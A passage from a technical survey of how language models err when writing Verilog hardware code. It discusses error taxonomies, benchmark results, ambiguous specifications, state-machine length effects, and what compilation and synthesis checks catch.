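*ChipCraftBrain* (Eryilmaz, 2026) describes a later system, a company's product, that handles some of these tasks without a language model. It solves truth tables and Karnaugh maps (truth tables laid out as grids) with a standard algorithm. It sends waveforms to a language model with special instructions, including one to find where a counter returns to 0 from the values shown rather than guess from its width in bits. A guess from the width would be wrong for a decade counter, which returns to 0 after 9 even though its four bits can hold values up to 15. The whole system averaged 97.2% on VerilogEval-Human over seven runs, but it also retries after errors, so the score is weak evidence about the symbol handling alone.

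### How newer models do

HAVEN's test dates from January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. HAVEN's best version scored 61.1% on the full VerilogEval-Human benchmark, and GPT-4 scored 43.5%. When Liu, Yang and colleagues ran the same 156 problems on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.8% on single attempts without tools.

Results for the 44 symbolic tasks were not reported separately, but the problems were sorted by kind. On the 32 state-machine problems, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.1%. On the 40 combinational problems, which include truth tables, Karnaugh maps and some waveforms, Opus scored 93.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%.

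Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*. They examined 306 faulty designs from five models by hand. Four of the models, including GPT-4 Turbo, each produced between 23 and 28 faulty designs by misreading tables, maps, diagrams or waveforms. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model from December 2025, produced two such designs. Both involved waveforms, and converting the waveforms into a kind of truth table fixed them.

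The best models therefore no longer have much trouble with typed-out symbols of this size, but real waveforms are far bigger. *WaveformQA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about waveforms, uses recordings from five open-source processors, with 338 to 4,185 signals per recording.

In *From Mirage to Grounding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a module header, which lists the names of the ports, and an image of a circuit diagram. They then replaced the image with a blank one, and repeated both tests with meaningless names such as `val_0` in the header and the diagram. The table shows the share of circuits that passed.

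| Model | Real names, diagram | Real names, blank image | Meaningless names, diagram | Meaningless names, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 47.9% | 24.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 63.5% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

With real names, both models did better without the diagram. They were guessing from the header. For example, a module with outputs called `sum` and `cout` (carry out) is probably an adder. Once the names were gone, GPT-5.4 got some use out of the diagrams, but Claude Opus 4.6 apparently got very little. The circuits were not too hard for these two models, since they had written the reference solutions from the original problems.

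HAVEN's taxonomy has no category for this failure because the code is often correct, though only when the user wants the usual circuit for those port names. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a small model partly on diagrams with meaningless names, and it scored 46.1% with real names and 42.5% without them. They also trained it to refuse blank images, which it did at least 92% of the time.

Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *CircuitWeave* that adding a picture to a written specification lowered a small untrained model's pass@1 by 3.0 points. After they trained the model to list what the text and the picture each require before writing code, adding the picture raised its pass@1 by 8.5 points, to 46.6%. But the pictures were drawn from the text and contained no independent information, and they did not test the model with blank images, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from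 reading the pictures.

### Where the types overlap

HAVEN names its types of error after their causes, which are misreading, missing knowledge or bad reasoning. But each label is based on the finished code, and different causes can produce the same code.

Yang, Teng and colleagues classify the missing `default` as a corner-case error, although it affects three of the four possible inputs. It could equally be a failure to follow stated logic, since the prompt says "otherwise 0". It could also be a knowledge error, since a programmer used to Python may not know that an output without a value turns into a latch. The example of a wrong expression also fits more than one category. The model's line begins `assign output =`, and `output` is a reserved word in Verilog, so taken literally the line is also a syntax error.

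The counter that reaches 10 looks like plain bad arithmetic, but there is another explanation. In ordinary software, this works perfectly:

```text
q = q + 1
if q > 9 then q = 0
```

In software, the test runs after the addition, so it checks the new value, 10, and resets it to 0 before anything reads it. In the Verilog counter, the test uses the old value of `q`, so 10 appears at the output for a whole clock cycle. A model that wrote `q > 4'd9` may have reasoned correctly but assumed that Verilog runs like software, which would make this a knowledge error.

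Reset errors are just as hard to explain. A model asked for an asynchronous reset may write a synchronous one because it doesn't know how to write the asynchronous kind, overlooked a word in the prompt, or has seen synchronous resets more often. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, an asynchronous reset where the prompt asked for a synchronous one. A model that makes this mistake evidently knows the asynchronous syntax.

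That design, a receiver for serial data, had three other faults. It shifted the bits in the wrong direction, assigned a value to a wire inside an `always` block, and had no state for handling errors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count such a design in more than one category, so their category totals add up to 377 for the 306 designs. *VHDLSuite* (2026), which covers the related language VHDL, uses a language model to assign up to three labels to each failure.

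HAVEN's ablation counts problems solved rather than errors of each type, so it does not establish which causes are real. The 12.3-point gain does not show that the knowledge data reduced knowledge errors, because each of the two training sets might have helped with both types or simply given the models more practice.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues diagnose errors better by changing the prompt and trying again. In one case, a model failed when given a Karnaugh map but succeeded when given the same content as a list, so they attributed the failure to the map format. In another case, a model failed to detect overflow in an addition until the prompt explained what overflow is, so they attributed the failure to missing knowledge. This method can misidentify the cause, because a model that succeeds only some of the time may pass the second attempt by chance.

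Zhang, Liu and colleagues also traced some errors to the prompt itself, a cause that HAVEN leaves out. One VerilogEval problem calls for a circuit that detects any change in a signal, but then describes only changes from 0 to 1. The reference design detects changes in both directions, so a model that follows the narrower description fails. The researchers attributed between 5 and 11 faulty designs from each of the five models to ambiguous descriptions.

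Liu, Yang and colleagues avoid some of the guesswork by sorting errors by the stage at which they appear. Code may fail when a tool parses it, break a rule of the language at a later stage, or compile and then fail in simulation. They divide simulation failures by whether the model solves the problem in any of ten attempts. If it never does, they conclude that it lacks the necessary knowledge.

All 17 models they compared failed the same six problems on every attempt, which they attribute to complex reasoning over time or unusual specifications. That explanation is doubtful for one of the six, which asks for eight flip-flops that load their inputs on the rising clock edge. This takes a single line of Verilog, `always @(posedge clk) q <= d;`, and it is very hard to believe that none of the models can write it. A fault in the problem or its test seems much more likely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues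 found that some VerilogEval reference designs set a starting value that isn't in the prompt, so a model can follow the prompt exactly and still fail.

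## Why models depart from the specification

Researchers usually give four explanations for specification mismatches: training data contains little Verilog, models carry over patterns from ordinary software, specifications leave details open, and a large circuit has more states and clock cycles than a model can track without error. The quality of the evidence for these explanations varies widely.

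### Counting errors by cause

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed count, which covers all 306 faulty designs that five models produced on the 156 VerilogEval problems. If a design broke a rule of Verilog but would have been correct as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), they blamed a lack of Verilog knowledge. If the pseudocode was also wrong, they concluded that the model had misunderstood the task and looked for the reason.

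| Cause | Errors, all five models | Share | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grasp of circuit concepts | 139 | 37% | 43 | 6 | 58% |
| Misread tables, maps, diagrams or waveforms | 103 | 27% | 28 | 2 | 67% |
| Lack of Verilog knowledge | 51 | 14% | 25 | 2 | 65% |
| Missed details in long descriptions | 45 | 12% | 11 | 3 | 36% |
| Ambiguous descriptions | 39 | 10% | 11 | 5 | 44% |

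The shares are out of all 377 errors. The count for Verilog knowledge is slightly uncertain because it appears as 41 or 47 elsewhere in the study.

The last column shows how often targeted corrections worked. A rule checker fills gaps in the description, and a converter turns maps and waveforms into truth tables. A search of about 500 annotated circuits and 15 notes on common Verilog mistakes supplies missing knowledge. Designs that still fail go through up to ten rounds of simulation and debugging. These steps repaired 195 of the 306 designs. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 89.1% to 98.1%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 58.3% to 91.0%.

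These repairs are weaker evidence about causes than they look. Each correction also gives the model another attempt, and the system needs a testbench to check whether the design still fails. The search can also return something close to the answer. One problem asks for a flip-flop that responds to both clock edges, and the example entry that Zhang and colleagues print is nearly identical to the benchmark's own solution, including the register names `qp` and `qn`.

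Zhang and colleagues conclude that most errors come from missing knowledge and unclear or unfamiliar input, not from poor reasoning. This conclusion depends on what counts as knowledge. One problem asks for a machine that receives a number one bit at a time, lowest bit first, and outputs its two's complement, the usual code for the negative of a number. The machine should copy every bit up to and including the first 1, then invert the rest. The faulty design copied only the first bit and inverted everything after it. Zhang and colleagues class this as a weak grasp of circuit concepts, but a model could know what a two's complement is and still fail to work out the rule for computing it.

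### Scarce training data

Companies keep most hardware designs secret because they are valuable property, which leaves much less Verilog than Python available for training. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason language models have helped hardware engineers less than programmers.

To make up for the shortage, researchers often have one model write training material for another, as the HAVEN team did. *HDLCoRe* (Ping, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two other well-known cases. GPT-3.5 wrote both the task descriptions and the code for RTLCoder, and it wrote descriptions of existing code for CodeV. A syntax check cannot detect a description that leaves out an asynchronous reset or gives the wrong bit order. A model trained on enough of these pairs could learn to give such details little weight. This is a plausible inference, but confirming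 it would require counting the wrong descriptions and comparing models trained with and without them.

There is better evidence that Verilog training helps. CodeV-R1, a model with 7 billion parameters trained specifically on Verilog, made only 3 errors that Zhang and colleagues attributed to a lack of Verilog knowledge. Qwen2.5-Coder, a general coding model more than four times the size, made 13. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Verilog training, because CodeV-R1 was also trained in step-by-step reasoning. The Verilog training also did little to reduce errors involving tables and diagrams, of which the two models made 23 and 27.

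HDLCoRe is meant to supply the missing knowledge without training. It finds similar designs in open datasets, adds them to the prompt along with advice for the type of circuit, and has the model write a testbench and work through it in text. On the 50 designs of the RTLLM 2.0 benchmark, the share of working designs rose from 12% to 40% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 42% to 52% for the version with 72 billion. The larger gain for the smaller model is consistent with a lack of knowledge, since smaller models presumably know less Verilog. However, the retrieved examples added at most 10 of the small model's 28 percentage points, and the rest came from the advice, planning and self-checking.

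### Habits from software

In most programming languages, statements run in the order in which they appear. Suppose a counter has an extra output, `last`, that should be 1 while the count is 9. Here are two versions, without the reset, the enable and the return to 0:

```verilog
// Version A
always @(posedge clk) begin
  q    = q + 4'd1;
  last = (q == 4'd9);
end

// Version B
always @(posedge clk) begin
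  last = (q == 4'd9);
  q    = q + 4'd1;
end
```

Swapping the two lines changes the circuit. Version A tests the new count, so `last` is 1 while `q` is 9. Version B tests the old count, so `last` comes one clock cycle late, when `q` is already 10.

With `<=` in place of `=`, the order of the lines makes no difference and both versions behave like B. A model that follows the order of version A, as a Python programmer would, and correctly uses `<=` therefore produces a signal that is one cycle late.

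It is hard to prove that software habits cause such errors. Zhang and colleagues found 18 designs that assigned a value to a wire inside an `always` block, which Verilog forbids. Habits from Python, which has no such rule, could explain the error, but so could ignorance of Verilog. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model that has learned little Verilog has to rely on something else, such as software habits.

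Another of their examples is a circuit that watches 32 signals and records every change from 1 to 0. It has to remember each signal's previous value, even during a reset. The model's design cleared this memory on reset, so it missed any signal that fell immediately afterwards. Zhang and colleagues blame a poor understanding of timing, but the model may equally have followed the common habit of setting everything to zero on reset.

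One remedy is to have the model classify the circuit before it writes any code. In *Classification-Based Automatic HDL Code Generation Using LLMs* (2024), the model first classifies the circuit as combinational or sequential, then follows a separate procedure for each type. HDLCoRe borrows this idea and also sorts tasks into simple and complex ones. In its ablation study, this sorting added 2 to 10 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. Advice about the type of circuit does seem to help, although it might do so by supplying knowledge rather than by breaking a habit.

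### Details the specification leaves open

Besides the style of a reset, a specification may leave out a multiplier's latency, which is the number of clock cycles before the result appears. It may also leave out how an adder handles overflow, when the sum is too large for the output. The output could wrap around to a small number or stay at the maximum. The code has to implement some behavior in each case, and a model will tend to pick whatever is most common.

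Zhang and colleagues describe a problem whose prompt leaves unclear whether an enable signal acts for as long as it is 1 or only at the moment it changes to 1. The model implemented the first reading, but the benchmark's reference design uses the second, so the model failed.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VClare*, directly tested the effect of poor specifications. They had a language model write an incomplete, a vague and a self-contradictory version of each of the 156 VerilogEval descriptions, then checked the results by hand and corrected unrealistic ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 81.8% of the original problems, 50.4% of the incomplete ones, 33.7% of the vague ones and 33.5% of the contradictory ones.

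The tests stayed the same, so a design could follow the damaged text and still fail. It is therefore a bit unfair to blame the model for all of these failures. Given the 50.4%, the model apparently guessed the missing detail correctly in many cases, or inferred it from the rest of the text. Filling a gap with the usual convention often works, so the gap may go unnoticed.

Zhao and colleagues then had the model look for pairs of conflicting statements, and an engineer picked the correct statement from each pair. This raised the score on contradictory descriptions from 33.5% to 55.6%, but the score on incomplete descriptions fell from 50.4% to 44.7%. The engineer could only choose between statements already in the text, so the process could not supply missing facts, and the edits sometimes made the descriptions worse.

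Damage may matter less in long specifications. On 53 designs made of several modules, the same kinds of damage lowered the score only from 35.8% to 34.2%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since a detail missing in one place often appears in another. But the model failed most of these tasks even with the original text, so its score had less room to fall.

Models can also follow a convention when the specification explicitly contradicts it. In *SpecLens*, Bing and Li (2026) used a task that includes LUI, a standard processor instruction that loads a value into the upper half of a register. They changed one sentence of the specification so that LUI used 8 bits in an unusual way. With three common styles of prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini still frequently wrote the standard version. Bing and Li don't give a rate, but the result is good evidence that convention influences the code models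 write.

SpecLens looks for unclear points in a specification by having a model write eight versions of the design and simulating them all with the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the specification is probably ambiguous. The system then adds a clarifying sentence and keeps it if the next eight versions agree more. On VerilogEval, this raised o3-mini's pass@1 to 86.2%, compared with 82.6% for a prompt with two worked examples. However, the method finds nothing to clarify when all eight versions make the same conventional choice, even if that choice is wrong.

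### Changing the prompt

Having a model rewrite an unclear specification before writing any code seems sensible. Collini and colleagues tested this in a larger experiment with 18 models and five prompt styles, each with and without worked examples. They collected 20 answers per task on two benchmarks, one scored by simulation and the other by formal equivalence checking.

Rewriting was the least reliable of the styles. On the simulation benchmark, it raised the pass@10 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 10.4 points and that of Claude Sonnet 4 by 6.7, but lowered that of VeriReason-7B, a model trained for Verilog, by 28.1. One likely reason is that the rewriting instruction included "fill in missing details", which encourages guessing. The guess then becomes part of the specification, and the model that writes the code cannot distinguish it from a real requirement.

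Some scores dropped for reasons other than a model misunderstanding the circuit. GPT-5 mini lost points because it added an unrequested testbench, which broke the scoring. Once Collini and colleagues removed the testbench, the model scored about as well as before.

Models trained narrowly on Verilog were especially sensitive to changes in the prompt. The two VeriThoughts models did well with a plain request, but without worked examples they scored 17 to 39 points lower with every other prompt style, on both benchmarks. Collini and colleagues think that training on one rigid format damaged the models' ability to follow other instructions. If so, narrow training meant to make up for scarce data can make models depart from what the user asked for.

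Collini and colleagues also searched automatically for better prompts, but the prompts they found did no better than a structured one they had written themselves. They infer a "capacity ceiling", meaning that no wording can make up for necessary hardware knowledge that a model lacks. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the search covered two fairly weak models, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4.1 nano, and looked for general instructions rather than facts about particular circuits. Such facts can help, as they did when Zhang and colleagues explained overflow to a model.

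### Long chains of states

A model writing a state machine with 50 states has many chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake is enough to make the code wrong. *LLM-FSM* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 state machines of 4 to 59 states.

A program generates a random graph of states and the transitions between them. GPT-5 turns the graph into a plausible device, such as a controller that reads from a flash memory chip, and lists all its states and transitions in a structured file. An existing tool converts the file into the reference design, and another program writes a testbench that uses every transition at least once. GPT-5 also writes a prose description of the device, which the tested models receive as their specification.

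A language model rebuilds the state machine from the prose, and a formal tool compares the result with the original to check that the prose leaves nothing out. Of 1,500 candidates, 1,085 passed this and an earlier check. The benchmark is unusually useful for studying the causes of hallucination because these checks largely rule out incomplete specifications.

| Size | States | Average transitions | Average words in specification | Average of 18 models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
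|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4–14 | 12 | 409 | 65.2% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Medium | 14–27 | 32 | 780 | 41.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Large | 27–59 | 65 | 1,265 | 21.5% | 59.8% | 70.0% |

These scores are for Verilog written directly from the prose. Some of the failed designs Wu and colleagues examined had missing or extra transitions, and others left a state a cycle too early or too late.

The drop looks dramatic, but a very small and constant error rate would explain most of it. Suppose a model gets each transition right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets a machine with *n* transitions right with probability *pⁿ*. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on small machines implies a *p* of about 99.6%, which would give about 78% on large ones. The real figure was 70%, so large machines do seem somewhat harder than their number of transitions alone would suggest. (They also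 have longer specifications, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.)

Wu and colleagues also had the models write the structured file instead of Verilog and let the tool produce the code. The average over all sizes barely changed, from 42.6% to 42.3%, which suggests that Verilog wasn't the main obstacle. But some models changed much more, with Gemini 2.5 Pro improving from 59.0% to 70.4% and GPT-5 mini falling from 65.0% to 41.5%. Some of the failures were mistakes in the file's format.

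Training on smaller machines can improve a model's performance on large ones. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on correct solutions to small and medium machines, including the reasoning Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out. Qwen3-14B's score on large machines, which were not in the training data, rose from 4.5% to 34.3%.

### Signs of correctness inside the model

A model may also contain, but not fully use, information about whether its code is right. In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in attention heads, which control how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text.

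They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B pairs of designs for the same task. Some pairs had one correct design and one incorrect design, and others had two correct designs written differently. For each head, they calculated

*S* = *D*(correct, incorrect) − *D*(correct, other correct)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two patterns of attention differ. The subtraction is meant to remove differences of style. A high *S* means that the head responds more strongly to a functional error than to a different way of writing the same circuit.

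When the researchers combined the activations of the highest-scoring heads, correct and incorrect designs formed largely separate groups. That alone is weak evidence, because the combined activations contain so many numbers that two small groups can often be separated by chance.

Two further experiments are more convincing. Switching off the selected heads hurt accuracy much more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Akyash and colleagues also steered the model by pushing the activations of the selected heads, at each step, towards the average for correct designs. This raised pass@1 on VerilogEval from 37.1% to 48.7%, and on CVDP, a harder benchmark, from 10.2% to 16.6%. With ten attempts, the gain on VerilogEval shrank to about 6 points, while the gain on CVDP stayed at about 6.

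So the model had some ability that it did not use in normal generation, and missing knowledge cannot explain all of its failures. This does not establish that the model knew its code was wrong, because the researchers took their readings at the end of each design, and recognizing a mistake in finished code is different from avoiding it while writing. Steering also reduced syntax errors, so the heads may partly track the general quality of code.

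### What better models can and cannot fix

Errors from gaps in knowledge have fallen the most. Errors from a lack of Verilog knowledge fell from 25 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and errors from a weak grasp of circuits fell from 43 to 6. Errors from ambiguous descriptions fell only from 11 to 5, so their share of all errors rose from about 9% to 28%, though the second figure is rough because DeepSeek made so few errors.

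Models also make fewer mistakes in long chains of states than they used to, but the error rate per transition has to keep falling for larger designs to work. If a model gets each transition right 99.6% of the time, a machine with 65 transitions will usually work, but one with 500 will work only about 15% of the time.

Even a more capable model may not be able to resolve an ambiguous specification, because the design decision was never written down. It may find the answer in the rest of the project, for example if every other module uses an asynchronous reset. Otherwise, it can only request clarification, or choose one reading and state the assumption clearly enough for an engineer to notice.

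## What compilation and synthesis checks catch

The easiest checks to run on generated Verilog come from the tools that turn it into a circuit. These checks usually take seconds and need neither a testbench nor a reference design, because they compare the code only with the rules of Verilog, not with the specification. They catch a specification mismatch only if it also breaks one of those rules.

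### From parsing to synthesis

The first stage, parsing, checks grammar. A parser rejects a misspelt keyword such as `modul`, a `begin` without an `end`, and the Python-style `def adder_4bit()` from HAVEN's taxonomy.

Elaboration then connects the modules, ports and parameters into one design. Suppose a larger circuit contains this line:

```verilog
decade_counter u1 (.clk(clk), .rst_n(rst_n), .enable(en), .q(count));
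```

Code that instantiates `decade_counter` and connects a port named `enable` is syntactically valid, but elaboration fails because the module's port is named `en`. Elaboration also fails if the model invented the module and no file defines `decade_counter`.

Compilation doesn't catch every undeclared signal. A tool rejects `assign y = a & bb;` if nothing declares `bb`. But if the model mistypes `count` as `cuont` when connecting a counter's four-bit output, Verilog by default creates a one-bit wire named `cuont`. The design still compiles, although three of the output bits are unconnected and nothing drives `count`.

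A lint tool flags legal code that is probably wrong, such as signals of different widths, inputs that nothing uses, and combinational blocks that sometimes leave an output without a value. Most of its findings are warnings, so a benchmark that counts only errors will ignore them.

Synthesis has to turn the code into gates, and no gate corresponds to `$display`, which prints a message during simulation, or to a `while` loop whose length depends on an input. Synthesis tools also usually flag two `assign` lines that drive the same wire. A simulator accepts both lines and shows X whenever their values conflict, but on a chip one gate would pull the wire up while the other pulled it down.

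*VeriLadder* (2026), which describes a system for building Verilog datasets, counts a design as synthesizable if the open-source tool Yosys translates it into gates without errors. To rule out empty modules, the result must also contain at least one cell (a gate or register) before it goes on to further checks.

### What counts as a syntax pass

Researchers often report a syntax pass rate, the share of designs that compile. Yang and colleagues' review of 102 papers defines a version that allows *k* attempts, but the definition doesn't name a compiler, and compilers differ in strictness.

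Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, gave 32 models five attempts at each of 202 problems. Every design went first to Icarus Verilog, a free simulator, and then to Yosys. Of 32,320 attempts, 195 passed the Icarus parser but failed in Yosys:

- 59 had structural errors that the first parser missed, such as malformed `always` blocks.
- 50 referred to a missing module, because the model had left out the top-level module that the task required.
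- 41 used constructs that cannot become gates.
- 14 contained simulation commands such as `$display`.
- 14 ran past the 30-second limit for synthesis.
- 11 had illegal nesting, such as one `always` block inside another.

This is only 0.6% of all attempts, so choosing between these two tools would barely change an overall pass rate. *TuRTLe* (2025) similarly found that designs that work in simulation rarely fail synthesis.

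Fu and colleagues also report that open-weight models tend to fail early, by breaking basic rules of RTL code, while proprietary ones fail late. However, one weak model, Mistral-Nemo, accounts for 57 of the 92 open-weight failures, so the pattern may be poor evidence about the other open-weight models.

Other parts of the test setup can affect the results more than the compiler does. Liu and colleagues sorted the failures of 17 models by tool stage and found that 29.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers did not parse, the worst result among the proprietary models. In Fu and colleagues' test, the same model ranked first out of 32, with an average single-attempt score of 78.5 out of 100. It could hardly have scored that high if 29% of its answers had received zero for bad syntax. The two tests used different problems, but a difference in the prompts or in how the researchers extracted the code seems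 a more likely explanation for the conflicting results than a gap in the model's knowledge of Verilog.

Researchers also disagree about which rules belong at this stage. Liu and colleagues' static rules include using non-blocking assignments in clocked logic and avoiding unintended latches, but most compilers accept code that breaks either rule.

### Two wrong counters that compile

The first counter has the right ports and the right test for 9, but it keeps its count in a 3-bit register:

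```verilog
module decade_counter (
  input        clk, rst_n, en,
  output [3:0] q);

  reg [2:0] count;
  assign q = count;

  always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n)
    if (!rst_n)           count <= 3'd0;
    else if (en)
      if (count == 4'd9)  count <= 3'd0;
      else                count <= count + 3'd1;
endmodule
```

Three bits can hold at most 7, so the comparison with 9 is never true and the counter goes from 7 back to 0. If a circuit used it to divide a clock frequency by ten, the resulting clock would run 25% too fast. Verilog allows this because it pads the shorter value with zeros when widths differ. A strict lint tool would warn about the widths, but some tools give the same kind of warning for harmless lines such as `q <= q + 1`, where the plain 1 counts as a 32-bit number. Engineers who see hundreds of these warnings tend to stop reading them.

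The second counter has a reset input but never uses it:

```verilog
module decade_counter (
  input            clk, rst_n, en,
  output reg [3:0] q = 4'd0);

  always @(posedge clk)
    if (en)
      if (q == 4'd9)  q <= 4'd0;
      else            q <= q + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

In simulation, `q` starts at its declared value of 0, and the counter counts correctly. In hardware, the result depends on the type of chip. For field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), AMD's *Vivado Design Suite User Guide* (2023) says the tool sets a register to its declared value at power-up. Intel's *Quartus® Prime Standard Edition User Guide* (2021) describes the same behavior, including for values set in `initial` blocks. But synthesis tools for custom chips ignore such values, according to *Verilog checks on initialization*, a page by the design-tool maker Sigasi.

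On a custom chip, the counter could therefore start at any number from 0 to 15. It would recover from a start above 9 by counting up to 15 and then returning to 0, but nobody could know which number it started from.

The counter is wrong on an FPGA too, since the specification calls for a reset that works at any time. In a message to a standards mailing list, *synthesis query for byte/logic initial value*, Jones (2009) advised against relying on initial values because, without a reset, the only way to restore them is to reload the FPGA's whole configuration.

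A lint tool can report that nothing uses `rst_n`. If the code were synthesized for a custom chip, simulating the resulting gates would also reveal the problem, because `q` would start as X (unknown) and remain X.

### Where simulation and synthesis disagree

Initial values are one of several ways in which a simulation can differ from the finished circuit. An incomplete sensitivity list is another:

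```verilog
always @(a) y = a & b;
```

A simulator recalculates `y` only when `a` changes. If `a` is 1 and `b` rises from 0 to 1, the simulated output stays at 0. Synthesis builds an ordinary AND gate, whose output rises to 1. *Guide to HDL Coding Styles for Synthesis* (2000), a manual for Synopsys tools, warns of this mismatch. Writing `always @(*)` avoids it by making the block respond to every signal it reads.

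Race conditions are a third cause. In an example from the standards body Accellera (2002), one block uses blocking assignments to set `A` to 0 and then to 1 on a clock edge, while another block copies `A` into `B` on the same edge. A simulator may run the second block between the two assignments, so `B` can end up as either 0 or 1. Synthesis may also produce either value, which need not match the simulation.

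Simulated and synthesized behavior usually match, however, when code creates an unintended latch, as HAVEN's `case` statement without a `default` does. In 2000, engineers had to turn on a setting in Synopsys tools to get a warning about latches.

The `full_case` directive can remove the latch but make the synthesized circuit behave differently from the simulation. It makes the synthesis tool treat the listed cases as the only possible ones. HAVEN's example lists only the case where both inputs are 1, which sets the output to 1, so the tool may replace the whole circuit with a constant 1. The simulator treats the directive as a comment, so the output still holds its old value for any other inputs.

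### The gap between compiling and working

A high syntax pass rate can reveal little about whether generated code works. In January 2025, Yang and colleagues published results with HAVEN for GPT-4 on RTLLM v1.1, a benchmark of 29 designs. GPT-4 scored 100% on syntax and 65.5% on function at pass@5, which counts a design as solved if at least one of five attempts passes. For 10 of the 29 designs, at least one attempt compiled but none worked correctly.

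Four other models all scored 93.1% on syntax, but their functional scores ranged from 27.6% for StarCoder to 48.3% for two models trained on Verilog. One version of HAVEN had a lower syntax score than GPT-4, at 92.8%, but a slightly higher functional score, at 66.0%.

In newer models, too, parsing and static checks catch fewer faulty answers than simulation does. On VerilogEval-Human, Liu and colleagues found that only 1.8% of GPT-5.4's answers failed to parse or broke a static rule, but another 16.6% failed in simulation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.7% and 6.4%.

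### GRADE-RTL

*GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues, 2026) separated the stages more finely and used larger designs. It tested five models specialized in Verilog and four general-purpose models on ten hardware designs from the public collection OpenCores, including an AES encryption circuit, a serial port and a small processor.

Each design had to pass five checks in order, the last of which was a formal comparison with a trusted reference design. The model had up to three attempts at each design, and after a failure it received a short message about the first check it had failed. For each of the 90 combinations of model and design, the table shows where the best attempt first failed.

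| Check | Verilog models (50) | General models (40) | All failures | Designs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the required ports | 27 | 0 | 27 | 63 (70%) |
| Compiles | 10 | 0 | 10 | 53 (59%) |
| Elaborates | 4 | 13 | 17 | 36 (40%) |
| Has no placeholders or missing logic | 2 | 13 | 15 | 21 (23%) |
| Matches the reference | 4 | 0 | 4 | 17 (19%) |

All 40 designs from the general-purpose models compiled, but only 14 passed every check. The other 26 had broken connections between modules or unfinished logic. Seven of DeepSeek's ten designs failed at elaboration, and seven of Gemini's failed because their logic was incomplete. Claude did best, with seven designs that passed every check. No model produced a passing design for the SHA-256 hashing circuit or the Toom–Cook multiplier.

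Only four designs failed at the final comparison, but others may also have contained subtle functional errors, because testing stopped at each design's first failure. Susan and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and the models may have seen the OpenCores designs in training.

For some of the designs that passed, area, timing and power were measured after synthesis for a 65-nanometer chip with a 100 MHz clock. Timing is given as slack, the time left over in each 10-nanosecond clock cycle. Area and power are relative to the reference design, so 1.00 means equal.

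| Design | Model | Area | Power | Slack (ns) | Reference slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | RTLCoder | 0.90 | 0.33 | 6.76 | 6.70 |
| PID controller | Claude | 5.67 | 3.03 | 6.76 | 6.70 |
| Present cipher | Gemini | 0.87 | 0.06 | 8.76 | 9.04 |
| Present cipher | Claude | 1.01 | 0.08 | 8.57 | 9.04 |
| Present cipher | GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 9.05 | 9.04 |
| Schoolbook multiplier | OriGen | 1.51 | 1.91 | 8.67 | 2.35 |
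| Schoolbook multiplier | Gemini | 0.72 | 0.22 | 7.90 | 2.35 |
| Schoolbook multiplier | Claude | 1.38 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 2.35 |
| UART serial port | Claude | 0.96 | 0.71 | 8.31 | 7.54 |
| UART serial port | GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 8.71 | 7.54 |
| Wishbone memory | Claude | 1.20 | 0.77 | 8.33 | 6.34 |

All 11 designs met the timing target, six were smaller than the reference and nine used less power. But Claude's PID controller, a circuit that steers a motor or heater towards a target value, took up almost six times the area of the reference. Claude's multiplier met the timing target with only 0.41 nanoseconds to spare. Results on an FPGA varied most for the multiplier and least for the serial port and memory.

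In the power figures for the Present cipher, the reference uses more than 12 times as much power as any generated version, although their areas are similar. Different assumptions about how often the signals switch could explain this gap better than a real difference in quality.

Fu and colleagues include such costs in their score. A design that fails any check gets zero, and a working one gets 100 divided by its cost, up to a maximum of 100:

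cost = 0.5 · (area / reference area) + 0.5 · (delay / reference delay) + 0.1 · (extra synthesis warnings)

A working circuit with twice the reference area, the same delay and no extra warnings has a cost of 1.5 and scores 67. GPT-5.4-Pro ranked ninth by pass rate and second by this score.

### Repairing code with compiler messages

A compiler reports what is wrong and usually where, so an obvious remedy is to send its message back to the model. *RTLFixer* (2023) made this approach well known. The model receives the compiler's message along with advice that human experts wrote for that kind of error, then revises the code and tries again. This fixed 98.5% of the compilation errors in a test set, though the rate depended partly on whether the messages came from Icarus Verilog or Intel's Quartus.

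Far fewer of the repaired designs worked than compiled. Pass@1 rose from 26.7% to 36.8% on VerilogEval-Human and from 11% to 16% on RTLLM. *RTLFixer* reports that about 55% of errors in generated Verilog are syntax errors. If that holds for VerilogEval-Human, about 40 of every 100 answers had a syntax error, and repairing nearly all of them produced only about 10 more working designs, so roughly three quarters of the repaired designs would compile but still be wrong.

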